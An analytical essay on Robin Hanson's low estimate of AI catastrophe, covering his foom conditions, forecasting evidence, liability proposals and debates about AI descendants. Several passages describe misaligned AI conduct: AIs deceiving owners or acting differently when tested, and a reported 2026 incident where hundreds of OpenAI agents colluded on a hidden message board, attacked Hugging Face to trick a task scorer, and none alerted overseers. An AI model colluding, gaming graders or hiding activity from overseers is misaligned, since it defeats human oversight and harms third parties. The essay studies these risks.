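# Robin Hanson's 2023 post "AI Risk Convo Synthesis" and his low estimate of AI catastrophe

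## The post, the conversations behind it and the size of the estimate

*AI Risk Convo Synthesis* is a May 2023 blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson summarized a series of conversations about whether artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he is an associate professor there and has worked since 1988 on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He also wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), about an economy of computer emulations of human brains.

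Many of the people Hanson spoke with were worried about AI, some extremely, but they did not persuade him. Elsewhere he has put the chance of the best-known disaster scenario well below 1%. People who debate AI risk call such a figure a person's P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They disagree about what counts as comparable, which matters a good deal when interpreting Hanson's number.

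### Spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In *AI risk, again*, on 3 March 2023, Hanson (2023) described a Twitter feed full of people who thought companies were irresponsible to build and release such models, because one of them might have killed everybody. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a petition for a six-month moratorium on AI research progress. Ten thousand people had signed it by the time Hanson responded in April with *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette. Hanson was also responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had debated him on the subject in 2008. Yudkowsky had called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown, predicting that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die."

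Hanson thought that the two sides were talking past each other, and he invited a number of people to talk with him on the record. Aaronson, in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, confirms that their podcast was Hanson's idea. The post has a list of fourteen conversations. Among the partners were:

- Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations
- Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI
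- Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligent machine

Hanson published the synthesis on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, on 11 May 2023. Some of the conversations came out later. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists those with Tallinn and Yampolskiy under 12 May, the one with the podcaster David Orban under 15 May, and those with Daniel Faggella and Tom Edwards only in August. Hanson did write that "most" of the recordings were already up, but he must have either recorded the August conversations well ahead or added those two names afterwards.

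Hanson picked the people for the fourteen conversations himself, so they are not a survey, and he does not present them as one. He does not say which partner held which view, so a reader who wants to check his generalisations about what worried people believe has to listen to the recordings.

### The two studies that open the post

Hanson begins with public opinion. In a poll that Reason dates to 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov reported that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 46% in the post. Sixty-nine percent appeared to support a six-month pause in "some kinds of AI development".

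Hanson took his wording from *New survey*, a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, including the line that region, gender and political party made no meaningful difference. The summary's author had compared the groups by eye, without running statistical tests.

The 69% is the weaker of the two results. A commenter under *New survey* pointed out that the pause question told respondents about 1,000 technology leaders who had signed a letter in favour and mentioned nobody against, which probably pushed the answers up. The 46% looks more reliable. YouGov asked again with a changed questionnaire and found 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. This matters because the question originally came third, after questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about the pause, which may have primed people to worry. YouGov also found at least four other possible causes of extinction that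 concerned more Americans than AI did. The 46% doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it.

Hanson cites probabilities from a forecasting tournament that the economist Ezra Karger, of the Chicago Federal Reserve, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of the University of Pennsylvania, had organised. They compared experts with superforecasters, people with a strong measured record of predicting events. The median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger and Tetlock defined an existential catastrophe as an event after which fewer than 5,000 humans survive.

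Hanson got both figures from a press article published before the study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* later presented the full report. In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hanson had heard a rumour that, after discussion, the gap between the two groups had narrowed or was fairly small on nuclear war, bioterrorism and climate change, and remained large only on AI. He wanted to explain why AI was the exception. Although the superforecasters' 0.38% is close to his own estimate, he does not use it to argue for his view.

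All of these forecasts date from before ChatGPT, and since then some of them have come due. In 2025 the institute scored the 38 questions that had an answer by then, out of 172, and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The scoring looks at how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

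| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

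Forecasts made later have done little better. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sat on a newer forecasting panel, reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He found that superforecasters were again among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. In December 2024, a survey of over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

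There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and off by 20 percentage points on a test of hacking skill.

This should count against the 0.38% less than it might seem to. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks. The result therefore does little to support 3.9%. It does remove one reason for believing 0.38%, because people who trusted that figure on the strength of the superforecasters' good record now know that their record on this subject is poor.

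### The argument of the post

Hanson attributes the stubborn disagreement to differences in how strongly people favour humans over AIs, and says those who favour humans most also hold gloomier views about what AIs will be like. He asks why anyone should worry more about AI descendants than about biological ones. He argues that human values and habits have changed enormously and would keep changing without AI, with reason playing only a modest part. He thinks law and competition do much more than goodwill to keep the peace among people and among large organisations, and he expects early AIs to share many human habits because their makers will build them to fit into human jobs. So he objects when the most worried demand far stricter alignment (making an AI's behaviour and goals fit those its makers or users intend) than anyone demands of a person or a company. He attributes the intuition against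 AIs to evolved loyalties that people over-generalise, and admits that being on the autistic spectrum may make him more tolerant than most of strange styles of thought. He thinks it is much too early for strong regulation, even for someone who shares the partiality he rejects. He would accept some cheap measures, such as insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs, a requirement to train AI inside secure operating systems, and legal liability for "foom", a nickname for a sudden jump in which one small AI project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

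### How low the estimate is

The post contains no probability. Hanson's only comment there on the chance of disaster is that the arguments for "apocalypse soon" need "a coincidence of way too many unlikely factors", which he does not list. His numbers come from other places and are estimates of different things.

Some of the estimates attributed to Hanson are second-hand. Commenters on LessWrong reported, without a date or quotation, that he put the chance of an AI that could foom and destroy the world at about 1%, and that he considered this high enough to justify precautions. The 1% was for a very small group whose AI starts out at a millionth of the world economy or less and rapidly outgrows the rest. It excluded AI built by large corporations or governments, an arms race that ends in war, and competition among AIs that wipes out whatever humans value. The commenters put his estimate for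 all AI risk between 1% and 50%, and added that about 80% of what he meant by AI was brain emulations. This range deserves little weight because it is wide, paraphrased and mostly about a different technology, but it does suggest that the 1% was not his total.

In his April 2023 essay for Quillette, Hanson himself gave a figure of "much less than one percent probability overall". This again covers only foom, in the version in which an AI improves itself far faster than any earlier method allowed, begins to act on its own goals, and ends up with radically different ones. He called this implausible because it requires too many unlikely assumptions, and he wrote nearly the same thing in the post a month later.

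In the same essay, Hanson described other bad outcomes without estimating their probability. If an AI-dominated economy arrived suddenly, most humans might starve unless charity or insurance reached them. He thought this was perhaps not the most likely course but "likely enough to be worth considering". A coalition of AIs and human allies might also seize property by force and kill most people, which he considered possible with or without AI. Because "much less than one percent" doesn't cover these outcomes, it is not his P(doom). Hanson had also polled his Twitter followers on what they feared most from AI and called the winning answer the fear of foom. A reader commenting under *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) objected to that label, because he or she thought many who chose the answer had slower disasters in mind.

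The most recent figure appears to be from July 2024, when Hanson debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, Shapira gave his own P(doom) as about 50% and Hanson's as below 1%. The figure for Hanson is Shapira's summary of his opponent's view, and it has no deadline. That omission matters more because Shapira (2024), in *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*, titled the episode with a question about whether *near-term* extinction is plausible.

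Hanson's low estimate rests partly on his expectations about timing. According to *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis*, Shapira's write-up, Hanson thought that AI able to match humans in general could take a hundred years, because he judged progress by how fast machines take over human jobs. The last two years fit his view better by that measure than by benchmarks. Todd, who is not a sceptic, noted in October 2026 that large effects on employment and GDP had not yet appeared. Hanson still expects upheaval, but he gives a low probability to everyone dying of it. In Shapira's telling, his main scenario has the world economy's doubling time dropping abruptly from 15 years to two months.

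Hanson's more recent interviews show where his attention has gone but include no new estimate of AI catastrophe. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Faggella describes Hanson as warning that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust.

### What counts as doom

Hanson's estimate looks very low next to other well-known ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10 to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. These numbers are not directly comparable. Hubinger's covers ten years, the tournament's ran to 2100 and required that fewer than 5,000 people survive, and some surveys combine extinction and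 permanent loss of human control in a single question.

How Hanson treats peaceful displacement probably affects his estimate more than anything else. In the post he assumes that AIs will come to dominate the economy and that their values will then drift with less and less human influence. Since he expects this and still puts P(doom) below 1%, he cannot be counting it as doom. Many people who worry about AI would count at least some versions of it, especially those in which humans end up with no say over what happens to them.

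In an invented example, two people agree on every fact about AI. Each gives 0.5% to a violent takeover and 60% to a gradual, lawful handover after which AIs run civilisation and humans live on at the margins. If only one of them counts the handover as a catastrophe, that person will report a P(doom) of 60.5% and the other 0.5%, and no evidence about AI could resolve the difference. Hanson's disagreements with people like Yudkowsky are not all of this kind, since they also differ sharply over how likely a violent takeover is. But the ambiguity is large enough that Info-Tech Research Group could title a recent interview with him *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, even though he presents AIs in it as humanity's descendants and not as its greatest threat.

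## Why Hanson thinks a sudden AI takeover is very unlikely

The disaster that Hanson puts at well under 1% is foom, and in the May 2023 post he dismisses it in one sentence about too many unlikely factors coinciding. He had spelled out the factors earlier that spring, in his March post on AI risk, in his Quillette essay and most fully in *Foom Liability*, a blog post that proposes a legal remedy. The lists differ slightly. Merged, they come to six conditions:

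1. A project finds a single innovation that improves its AI enormously, far more than innovations usually do.
2. The innovation helps with nearly every kind of task, and goes on helping as the AI's abilities grow by many orders of magnitude.
3. The project keeps the innovation from its rivals for as long as the growth lasts.
4. The AI acts as an agent with plans and goals of its own, and not as a tool.
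5. Its goals change radically while it grows.
6. Its owners notice nothing wrong, or fail to act, until the AI can hide its plans or resist them.

In March, Hanson added that the AI would have to be extremely good at coordinating its own parts, since it would suddenly be running something larger than the rest of the world economy.

He accepts that all this is logically possible but objects that it is so far from past experience. Technologies rarely advance in one great jump or improve almost everything, and a single project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long. He doesn't find it obvious that capable AIs turn into agents, or that their values change radically as they grow. Companies also test and monitor their profitable systems heavily, so he doubts that they would miss such a change. He grants that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have come from a single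 innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in history, and each time a large part of the existing world grew together, whereas in foom one tiny part outgrows everything else.

### Multiplying the conditions

Hanson doesn't assign a probability to each condition. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30% chance and that they are independent. The chance of all six is then 0.3 to the sixth power, or about 0.07%, which fits his "much less than one percent" even though no single condition is far-fetched.

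The obvious objection is that the conditions are not independent. Each number in the product after the first should be the chance of that condition given all the earlier ones. An innovation big enough to qualify would probably make AI better at AI research, which would tend to improve its ability at most other things. Very fast growth leaves rivals little time to copy the innovation and owners little time to notice trouble. An AI that can run long research projects unsupervised is already close to being an agent. If each condition is given a 70% chance instead of 30%, the product is about 12%, some 160 times higher.

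That is a serious problem for anyone who multiplies carelessly, but it doesn't refute Hanson. The correlations mostly raise the chance of the later conditions once the first one holds, and have little effect on the chance of the first. With 10% for the great innovation and 70% for each of the other five conditions, the total is 1.7%. The total falls below 1% only if the innovation's chance is below about 6%, and below 0.1% only if that chance is below about 0.6%. So a person can accept the correlation and still agree with Hanson, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on his claim that enormous single jumps are very rare.

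The fifth condition may also be unnecessary. An AI could have unintended goals from the start and behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests. Hanson partly allows for this when he mentions that the AI might form and hide its own intentions before the explosion. Dropping the condition raises the first product from 0.07% to 0.24%, a much smaller effect than that of the correlation.

Another objection is that AI could cause a catastrophe without foom. Two governments in a crisis could each release hacking agents that follow orders too literally and wreck the other side's power grids and hospitals, without any secret breakthrough or change in the agents' goals. Hanson never meant his figure to cover such cases, so the objection only shows that the figure shouldn't be read as his P(doom). The objection is weaker against his policy views, since he expects smaller failures, which people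 can study and fix, to come before slower disasters.

### Lumpiness, from 2008 to 2023

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, where both then wrote. Hanson recalled the debate in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview that the research group AI Impacts recorded in September 2019. He said Yudkowsky had argued that the change would happen very fast and in one place, and that nobody could do much about it once it had begun. Since nobody could predict the date either, work on the problem had to start at once. Hanson thought this conclusion was reasonable for someone who believed the scenario, but he gave the scenario a much lower probability than Yudkowsky did, though more than zero.

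In the interview, Hanson used arithmetic to explain why lumpiness matters so much. Suppose that human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it could arrive in one jump at any moment, the chance of it arriving next year is about half a percent, which is high enough that somebody should prepare. If it takes a very large number of small steps, it may come 10% sooner or later than expected, but it will almost certainly not come next year.

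Hanson had several kinds of evidence that the steps are small. If citations measure the importance of research, the most important papers account for a fairly small share of the total, and the distribution looks the same in every field, including mathematics. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and the biggest jumps made up little of the total gain. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a large jump, but he recalled an analysis in which it was on trend after accounting for its computing power. He also thinks intelligence consists of many specialised tools, so there is no single essence of it for a lucky team to discover.

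This is decent evidence about innovation in general, but much weaker evidence about AI that improves AI. Citations measure how researchers distribute credit, and a better locomotive does little to help design the next one. One of Hanson's own examples also seems to count against his view. He told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have similar architecture, and that modest improvements in observation, imitation, motor control and speech took our ancestors past a threshold, after which culture could accumulate. He meant this as evidence against a fundamental breakthrough in the brain, but in his account small changes still produced a takeoff for one species and not for its closest relatives.

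Hanson said he would take sudden jumps seriously if someone showed that a better architecture makes a system 10 or 100 times better for the same effort. A 10% gain would not change his mind. When he worked as an AI researcher, he noticed that papers emphasized a system's architecture, but the good systems seemed to be good because people had put a lot of work into them.

He was confident that human-level AI was at least a century away, and possibly several. AI researchers usually said 40 or 50 years when asked directly, but he distrusted those answers. In one survey, they gave roughly twice as long when asked when most people would lose their jobs, even though that should happen soon after computers can do nearly everything more cheaply. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come in 20 years and extrapolate from their answers.

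Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, applied the same thinking to loss of control. He assumed that AI would spread as energy and transport technologies had, with many competing suppliers whose systems have similar prices and abilities. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. If an AI running a whole firm ignored the investors, they would face something like a coup, which would be bad for them but not much of a threat to anyone else. He wrote that jumps within narrow technologies average out over broad ones, and that "mental tasks" is a broader category than energy or transport. He was puzzled that many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenario yet considered early work on AI control urgent.

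In spring 2023 Hanson still expected an AI-dominated economy some time in the next few centuries, after a transition of about a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. The main change was in how he argued. In 2019 and 2022 he relied mostly on lumpiness, and in 2023 he added the agent, the changing goals and the inattentive owners as separate hurdles. He also moved from asking why people shouldn't wait to proposing a few things they could do in the meantime. After ChatGPT, some people argued that a system trained to predict the next word could, with enough data and hardware, match humans at almost anything. Hanson replied that this would not be enough for foom. To even try, the system would have to be very good at designing and testing new system architectures, and he saw no guarantee of success even then.

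### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Competition between laboratories looks much as Hanson said it would. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's best model 58 points on its general index, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. A day later Google led with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's nine-point gain was large for one release, but most of it went to catching up with Anthropic, and Google led by only one point. It soon lost that lead. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released three weeks later, at 61 points, in third place behind newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 and Anthropic's two best entries scored 58 each.

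These scores cover only models that a laboratory has shown to outsiders, so they can't rule out a secret lead. The gap between the best model and the best open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, built mostly on private test data. The change of tests may account for some of the increase. If the wider gap is real, the leaders are close to one another but increasingly far ahead of everyone else, which is less reassuring than the competition Hanson described.

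There is also some evidence that AI developers have secrets that would help their rivals. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR had unusual access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information it removed could speed up other developers. So at least one leading laboratory believes it knows things that would help its rivals. That is still far from a single innovation that gives a decisive advantage over everyone else, and rivals with similar test results presumably have secrets too.

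The fourth condition has become easier to meet. In 2023 Hanson could say that chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving, broadly capable agents of the foom scenario. Companies now deliberately build and sell agents, and Artificial Analysis ranks them on coding, scientific research and office work. These mostly pursue goals that users set, so they are agents in a weaker sense than Hanson's, but the scenario no longer requires a tool to become an agent by accident.

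His timelines have held up much worse. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for around 80% of the acceleration, from which the forecasters calculated that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 a probability of under 4%. They all now expect that in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

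One can discount this evidence a good deal. The estimate concerns a single company, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to combine the evidence. The forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in 2019 Hanson expected AI to take a century or more. Even if it takes ten times as long as the new forecasts predict, it would still arrive several times sooner than he expected.

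It is less clear what the acceleration means for foom. In March 2023, Hanson said an AI would need to be skilled at designing and testing AI systems before it could even attempt foom, and laboratories are now automating that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one.) But doubling a large company's pace over a year is very different from a small project outgrowing the world. Hanson wrote in Quillette that "fast" has rarely meant "lumpy". So far AI progress has been fast, with several companies moving more or less together.

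However, faster progress can turn a small lead into a large one. If a hypothetical laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival at the historical pace, its lead is worth three months of progress, which hardly matters. If AI researchers then make everyone's progress ten times faster, and the laboratory is still three months ahead, its lead is worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. This requires no great innovation or unusual secrecy. It seems to be the best way to argue that the first and third conditions are more probable without denying any of Hanson's evidence about locomotives. The argument depends on the lead still being three months after the speed-up, and rivals might well catch up faster too.

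The sixth condition, about the owners, has also become a little easier to imagine. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Their finding concerns models' abilities, not their goals, but owners who are unsure what a model can do will probably also have trouble identifying its goals.

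### What to do in the meantime

Hanson concludes from this that there is time to wait. In 2019 he compared early work on AI control to asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that later generations will know more about the systems, and that money invested now will pay for more research then. He wanted a small number of people, perhaps a hundred, to keep thinking about the problem, and some way of tracking progress so that everyone else would know when to start. He also worried that decades of false alarms would lead the public to ignore a real one.

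So he supports only measures that cost little if he is right about the risk and help a lot if he is wrong. The most developed is foom liability. Foom needs so many things to go wrong together, he argues, that for every full case there should be many near misses, in which an AI tries to deceive its owners and fails, say, or escapes their control but isn't able enough to do much harm. Making owners pay heavily for near misses would give them a reason to prevent the worst case as well. Liability would be strict, as it is for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, so that victims need not prove carelessness, and owners would have to carry insurance. The damages would be

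D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are self-improvement, agency, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property. Hanson leaves M and F open. With invented values of $10 million for M and 3 for F, an accident that does $2 million of harm costs the owner $36 million if one sign is present and about $2.9 billion if five are.

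Yudkowsky said he could see this helping if governments enforced it worldwide. LawAI, a legal research organisation, makes a similar proposal for a reason Hanson does not stress. It argues that nobody could collect damages after a real catastrophe, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts no longer working, so the law has to punish smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Both schemes depend on near misses happening before a catastrophe, and there might be few or none if foom were as abrupt as Yudkowsky fears.

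The second measure, robots-took-most-jobs insurance, addresses a sudden loss of wages rather than foom. A financial firm would take a broad bundle of assets, such as shares from around the world, and split each unit into two claims, one that pays out only if most people lose their jobs within a few years and one that pays out only if they don't. Workers would buy the first kind and investors the second. If investors put the chance at 5%, a worker could buy a claim on $100 of assets for roughly $5. Hanson thinks this would be cheaper and more reliable than a basic income paid out of local taxes, since the new AI wealth might be concentrated in a few places. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* mentions but does not develop the third measure, a rule that companies train AI only inside secure operating systems.

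The usual reply is that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies delay. Suppose that foom has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and that a pause would halve it. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save four million lives on average. Hanson answers that this assumes a pause does no harm and that the same progress would still arrive, only later. He fears that it might not arrive at all. Fear of nuclear accidents led to rules that, in his view, have kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years, and he thinks that excessive regulation is already slowing progress worldwide. A slowdown might also need a degree of central control that he finds dangerous. This is a fair answer to anyone who ignores the harms of a pause, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the benefits, and one industry is weak evidence for how a pause in AI would turn out.

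The stronger case against waiting uses Hanson's own rule. He said in 2019 that people should build up a research field shortly before they need it, so the decision to wait depends on how the time needed to build the field compares with the time left. With a century to go, waiting is sensible. Lifland and colleagues think there may be about a year left, and they call for an urgent pause because they don't believe companies are on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers. Even someone who rejects foom entirely could find that worrying. Hanson also wanted to wait until there were concrete systems to study, and many now exist.

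## Whether AI descendants are more dangerous than human ones

Hanson thinks foom is very unlikely and instead expects AIs to gradually come to own and run most of the economy. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he defends this slower future by comparing it with what human generations do to each other. He expects that even if nobody died of old age, later generations would become more capable, grow richer and push earlier ones out of positions of power. They might even deceive their elders and then rise up to take their property or their lives. He asks why anyone should worry more about AIs doing these things than about human descendants doing them.

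People who worry more about AI descendants than human ones have two fears. One is that AIs will take power or property by force. The other is that AIs will outcompete humans, perhaps lawfully, and fill the future with things that are worthless by human standards. Hanson answers both together, but someone could trust the courts to protect human savings and still be dismayed by what AIs do with everything else.

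### Law, competition and agency rents

Hanson claims that goodwill does little to keep the peace, which would mean that humans don't need AIs to love them. He wrote in Quillette that fear of punishment and disapproval is the main reason people rarely break laws or seize each other's property. Anyone planning a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition takes other people's assets, must also fear that success will encourage a second coalition to do the same to them. He thinks the same incentives restrain firms and governments, which he considers already superintelligent because they can do far more than any individual.

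Hanson concedes that AIs might stage a "grabby" revolution, seizing others' property, and that most humans might die in it. Any coalition that thinks it briefly has most of the force could try this. Working adults, for example, could kill all the retirees and take their savings. In a milder revolution, AIs would take only their own freedom. Hanson thinks humans who own other assets would lose little from this, because AIs can multiply so easily that competition would keep their wages near the cost of running them. He therefore advises against enslaving AIs that might resent it, since owners would lose little by freeing them and a revolt could be very bloody.

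In ordinary times, Hanson expects the losses to take the form of agency rents, which are the gains that managers or other agents take for themselves when the people they work for can't fully monitor them. An example is a chief executive who spends shareholders' money on a private jet. AIs would also collect these rents when they do work their owners can't follow, and the worst cases would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm. In March 2023, Hanson wrote on *Overcoming Bias* that people who are culturally distant from leaders, such as the poor, typically pay higher rents. Humans would be distant from AI managers and slower than them, but he considered even two to four times today's rents tolerable.

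Suppose, for example, that agents now take 5% of what a business earns and AI agents would take 20%. The owners' share would fall from 95% to 80%, but in an economy that doubles every three months, growth would make up for that in about three weeks. This holds only if the rents stop at 20%. Hanson thinks competition would keep them tolerable, and he points out that economists who study agency rents have found no sign that they rise with the gap in intelligence between agent and owner. This is weak reassurance because those economists studied humans, whose intelligence varies little compared with the gap he has in mind.

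In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (January 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objected that Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives will keep protecting humans when AIs have most of the hard power, meaning the means to compel others physically. Someone has to enforce court orders, and if the police and the army are largely AIs, humans are relying on some AIs to punish other AIs on their behalf.

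Hanson's example of the retirees further weakens his case, because workers have elderly parents and expect to be old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. AIs could also easily tell human property from their own, which weakens the argument that one seizure would lead to others. European settlers in North America, for example, took land from the people who lived there while enforcing each other's title deeds. Hanson could fairly answer that humans and AIs may own shares in the same companies, so taking the humans' shares would disrupt everyone's business. Shared ownership would give humans some protection, but far from a guarantee.

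Humans could also lose their protection without any violence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed humans to take part. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. David Duvenaud, a co-author, was one of Hanson's conversation partners. Such a loss of protection seems a more serious problem for Hanson than revolution does. He relies on law to restrain AIs, but he also accepts that humans may no longer be central to running civilisation, and whoever does run it will presumably write the laws.

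### Whether AIs would act together

A takeover by force needs a coalition, and Hanson thinks worried people imagine AIs as too alike and too good at coordinating. He expects better methods of coordination to help humans about as much as AIs. A reader commenting under Carlsmith's essay developed the idea by comparing AIs with clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united but don't try, because they have conflicting interests and don't think of themselves as a group. Conspirators also have to share their plan, and anyone they tell might expose it. Another reader replied that this assumes many AIs are robustly aligned, and that if they aren't, the result could be much the same for humans even without a unified coalition.

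An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence on this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were mostly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their tasks, so that they could trick it. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she had not expected this altruism towards peers, and that the agents did not free-ride on each other's work. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the agents considered alerting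 OpenAI, and none did.

This weakens the argument that conspiracies leak. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. So either the agents were much less likely than that to report, or their decisions were far from independent. The second is quite likely, since a single internal model was responsible for most of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. Copies of one model may all make the same choice, which is less likely among human conspirators because they differ in temperament and loyalty.

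The agents shared an interest in beating the scorer, but they were not a coalition against humanity, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Hanson could say that they allied because their interests aligned, as he would expect. He could add that AIs with rival owners or opposing tasks would be harder to unite, which this incident doesn't test. The investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI tools that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall finding.

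### How far values would drift without AI

Hanson answers the second fear by pointing to value drift, meaning changes in values over generations that don't come mainly from reasoning. He thinks such drift has been common throughout history, and he sees no fixed human core that would limit later changes. He expects change to speed up even without AI, helped by technologies such as genetic engineering and mind-reading.

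Hanson argues that AIs built for human jobs would start close to humans, and that their values would drift along with human values for as long as AIs were a minority of the economy. He expects many human legacies to survive in AIs even after that, when humans influence the drift less. He also expects our AIs to differ from an alien civilisation's AIs as much as humans now differ from the aliens' biological ancestors.

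The speed of these changes depends heavily on AI. Ten doublings make an economy about a thousand times larger. At today's pace of one doubling every 15 years, that takes 150 years, so nobody now alive would see the result. Hanson expects an AI economy to double every few months. If it doubled every three months, the same growth would take two and a half years. Over 40 years it would double 160 times, which would take 2,400 years at the present pace. This agrees with his remark in Quillette that people might live through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years.

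Hanson addressed speed in an older post, quoted in a forum thread by bgarfinkel. He argued that people who care less about distant generations should measure distance by how much has changed, not by the calendar. Ten doublings would then be equally remote whether they took 150 years or two and a half. This rule may be reasonable for deciding how much to care about strangers, but it is not much use to a 50-year-old who has to live in that world at 53. It also leaves out how little time there would be to notice and correct a mistake.

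The example also assumes that values change with each doubling of the economy, but Hanson offers no measurement of this. Factories that build more factories could multiply output without changing anybody's values. Bgarfinkel argues that technology and economics have changed societies more than drifting values have. Farming brought sharper hierarchies and widespread slavery, and people's values largely changed afterwards to fit. He agrees with Hanson that no generation really chose these outcomes.

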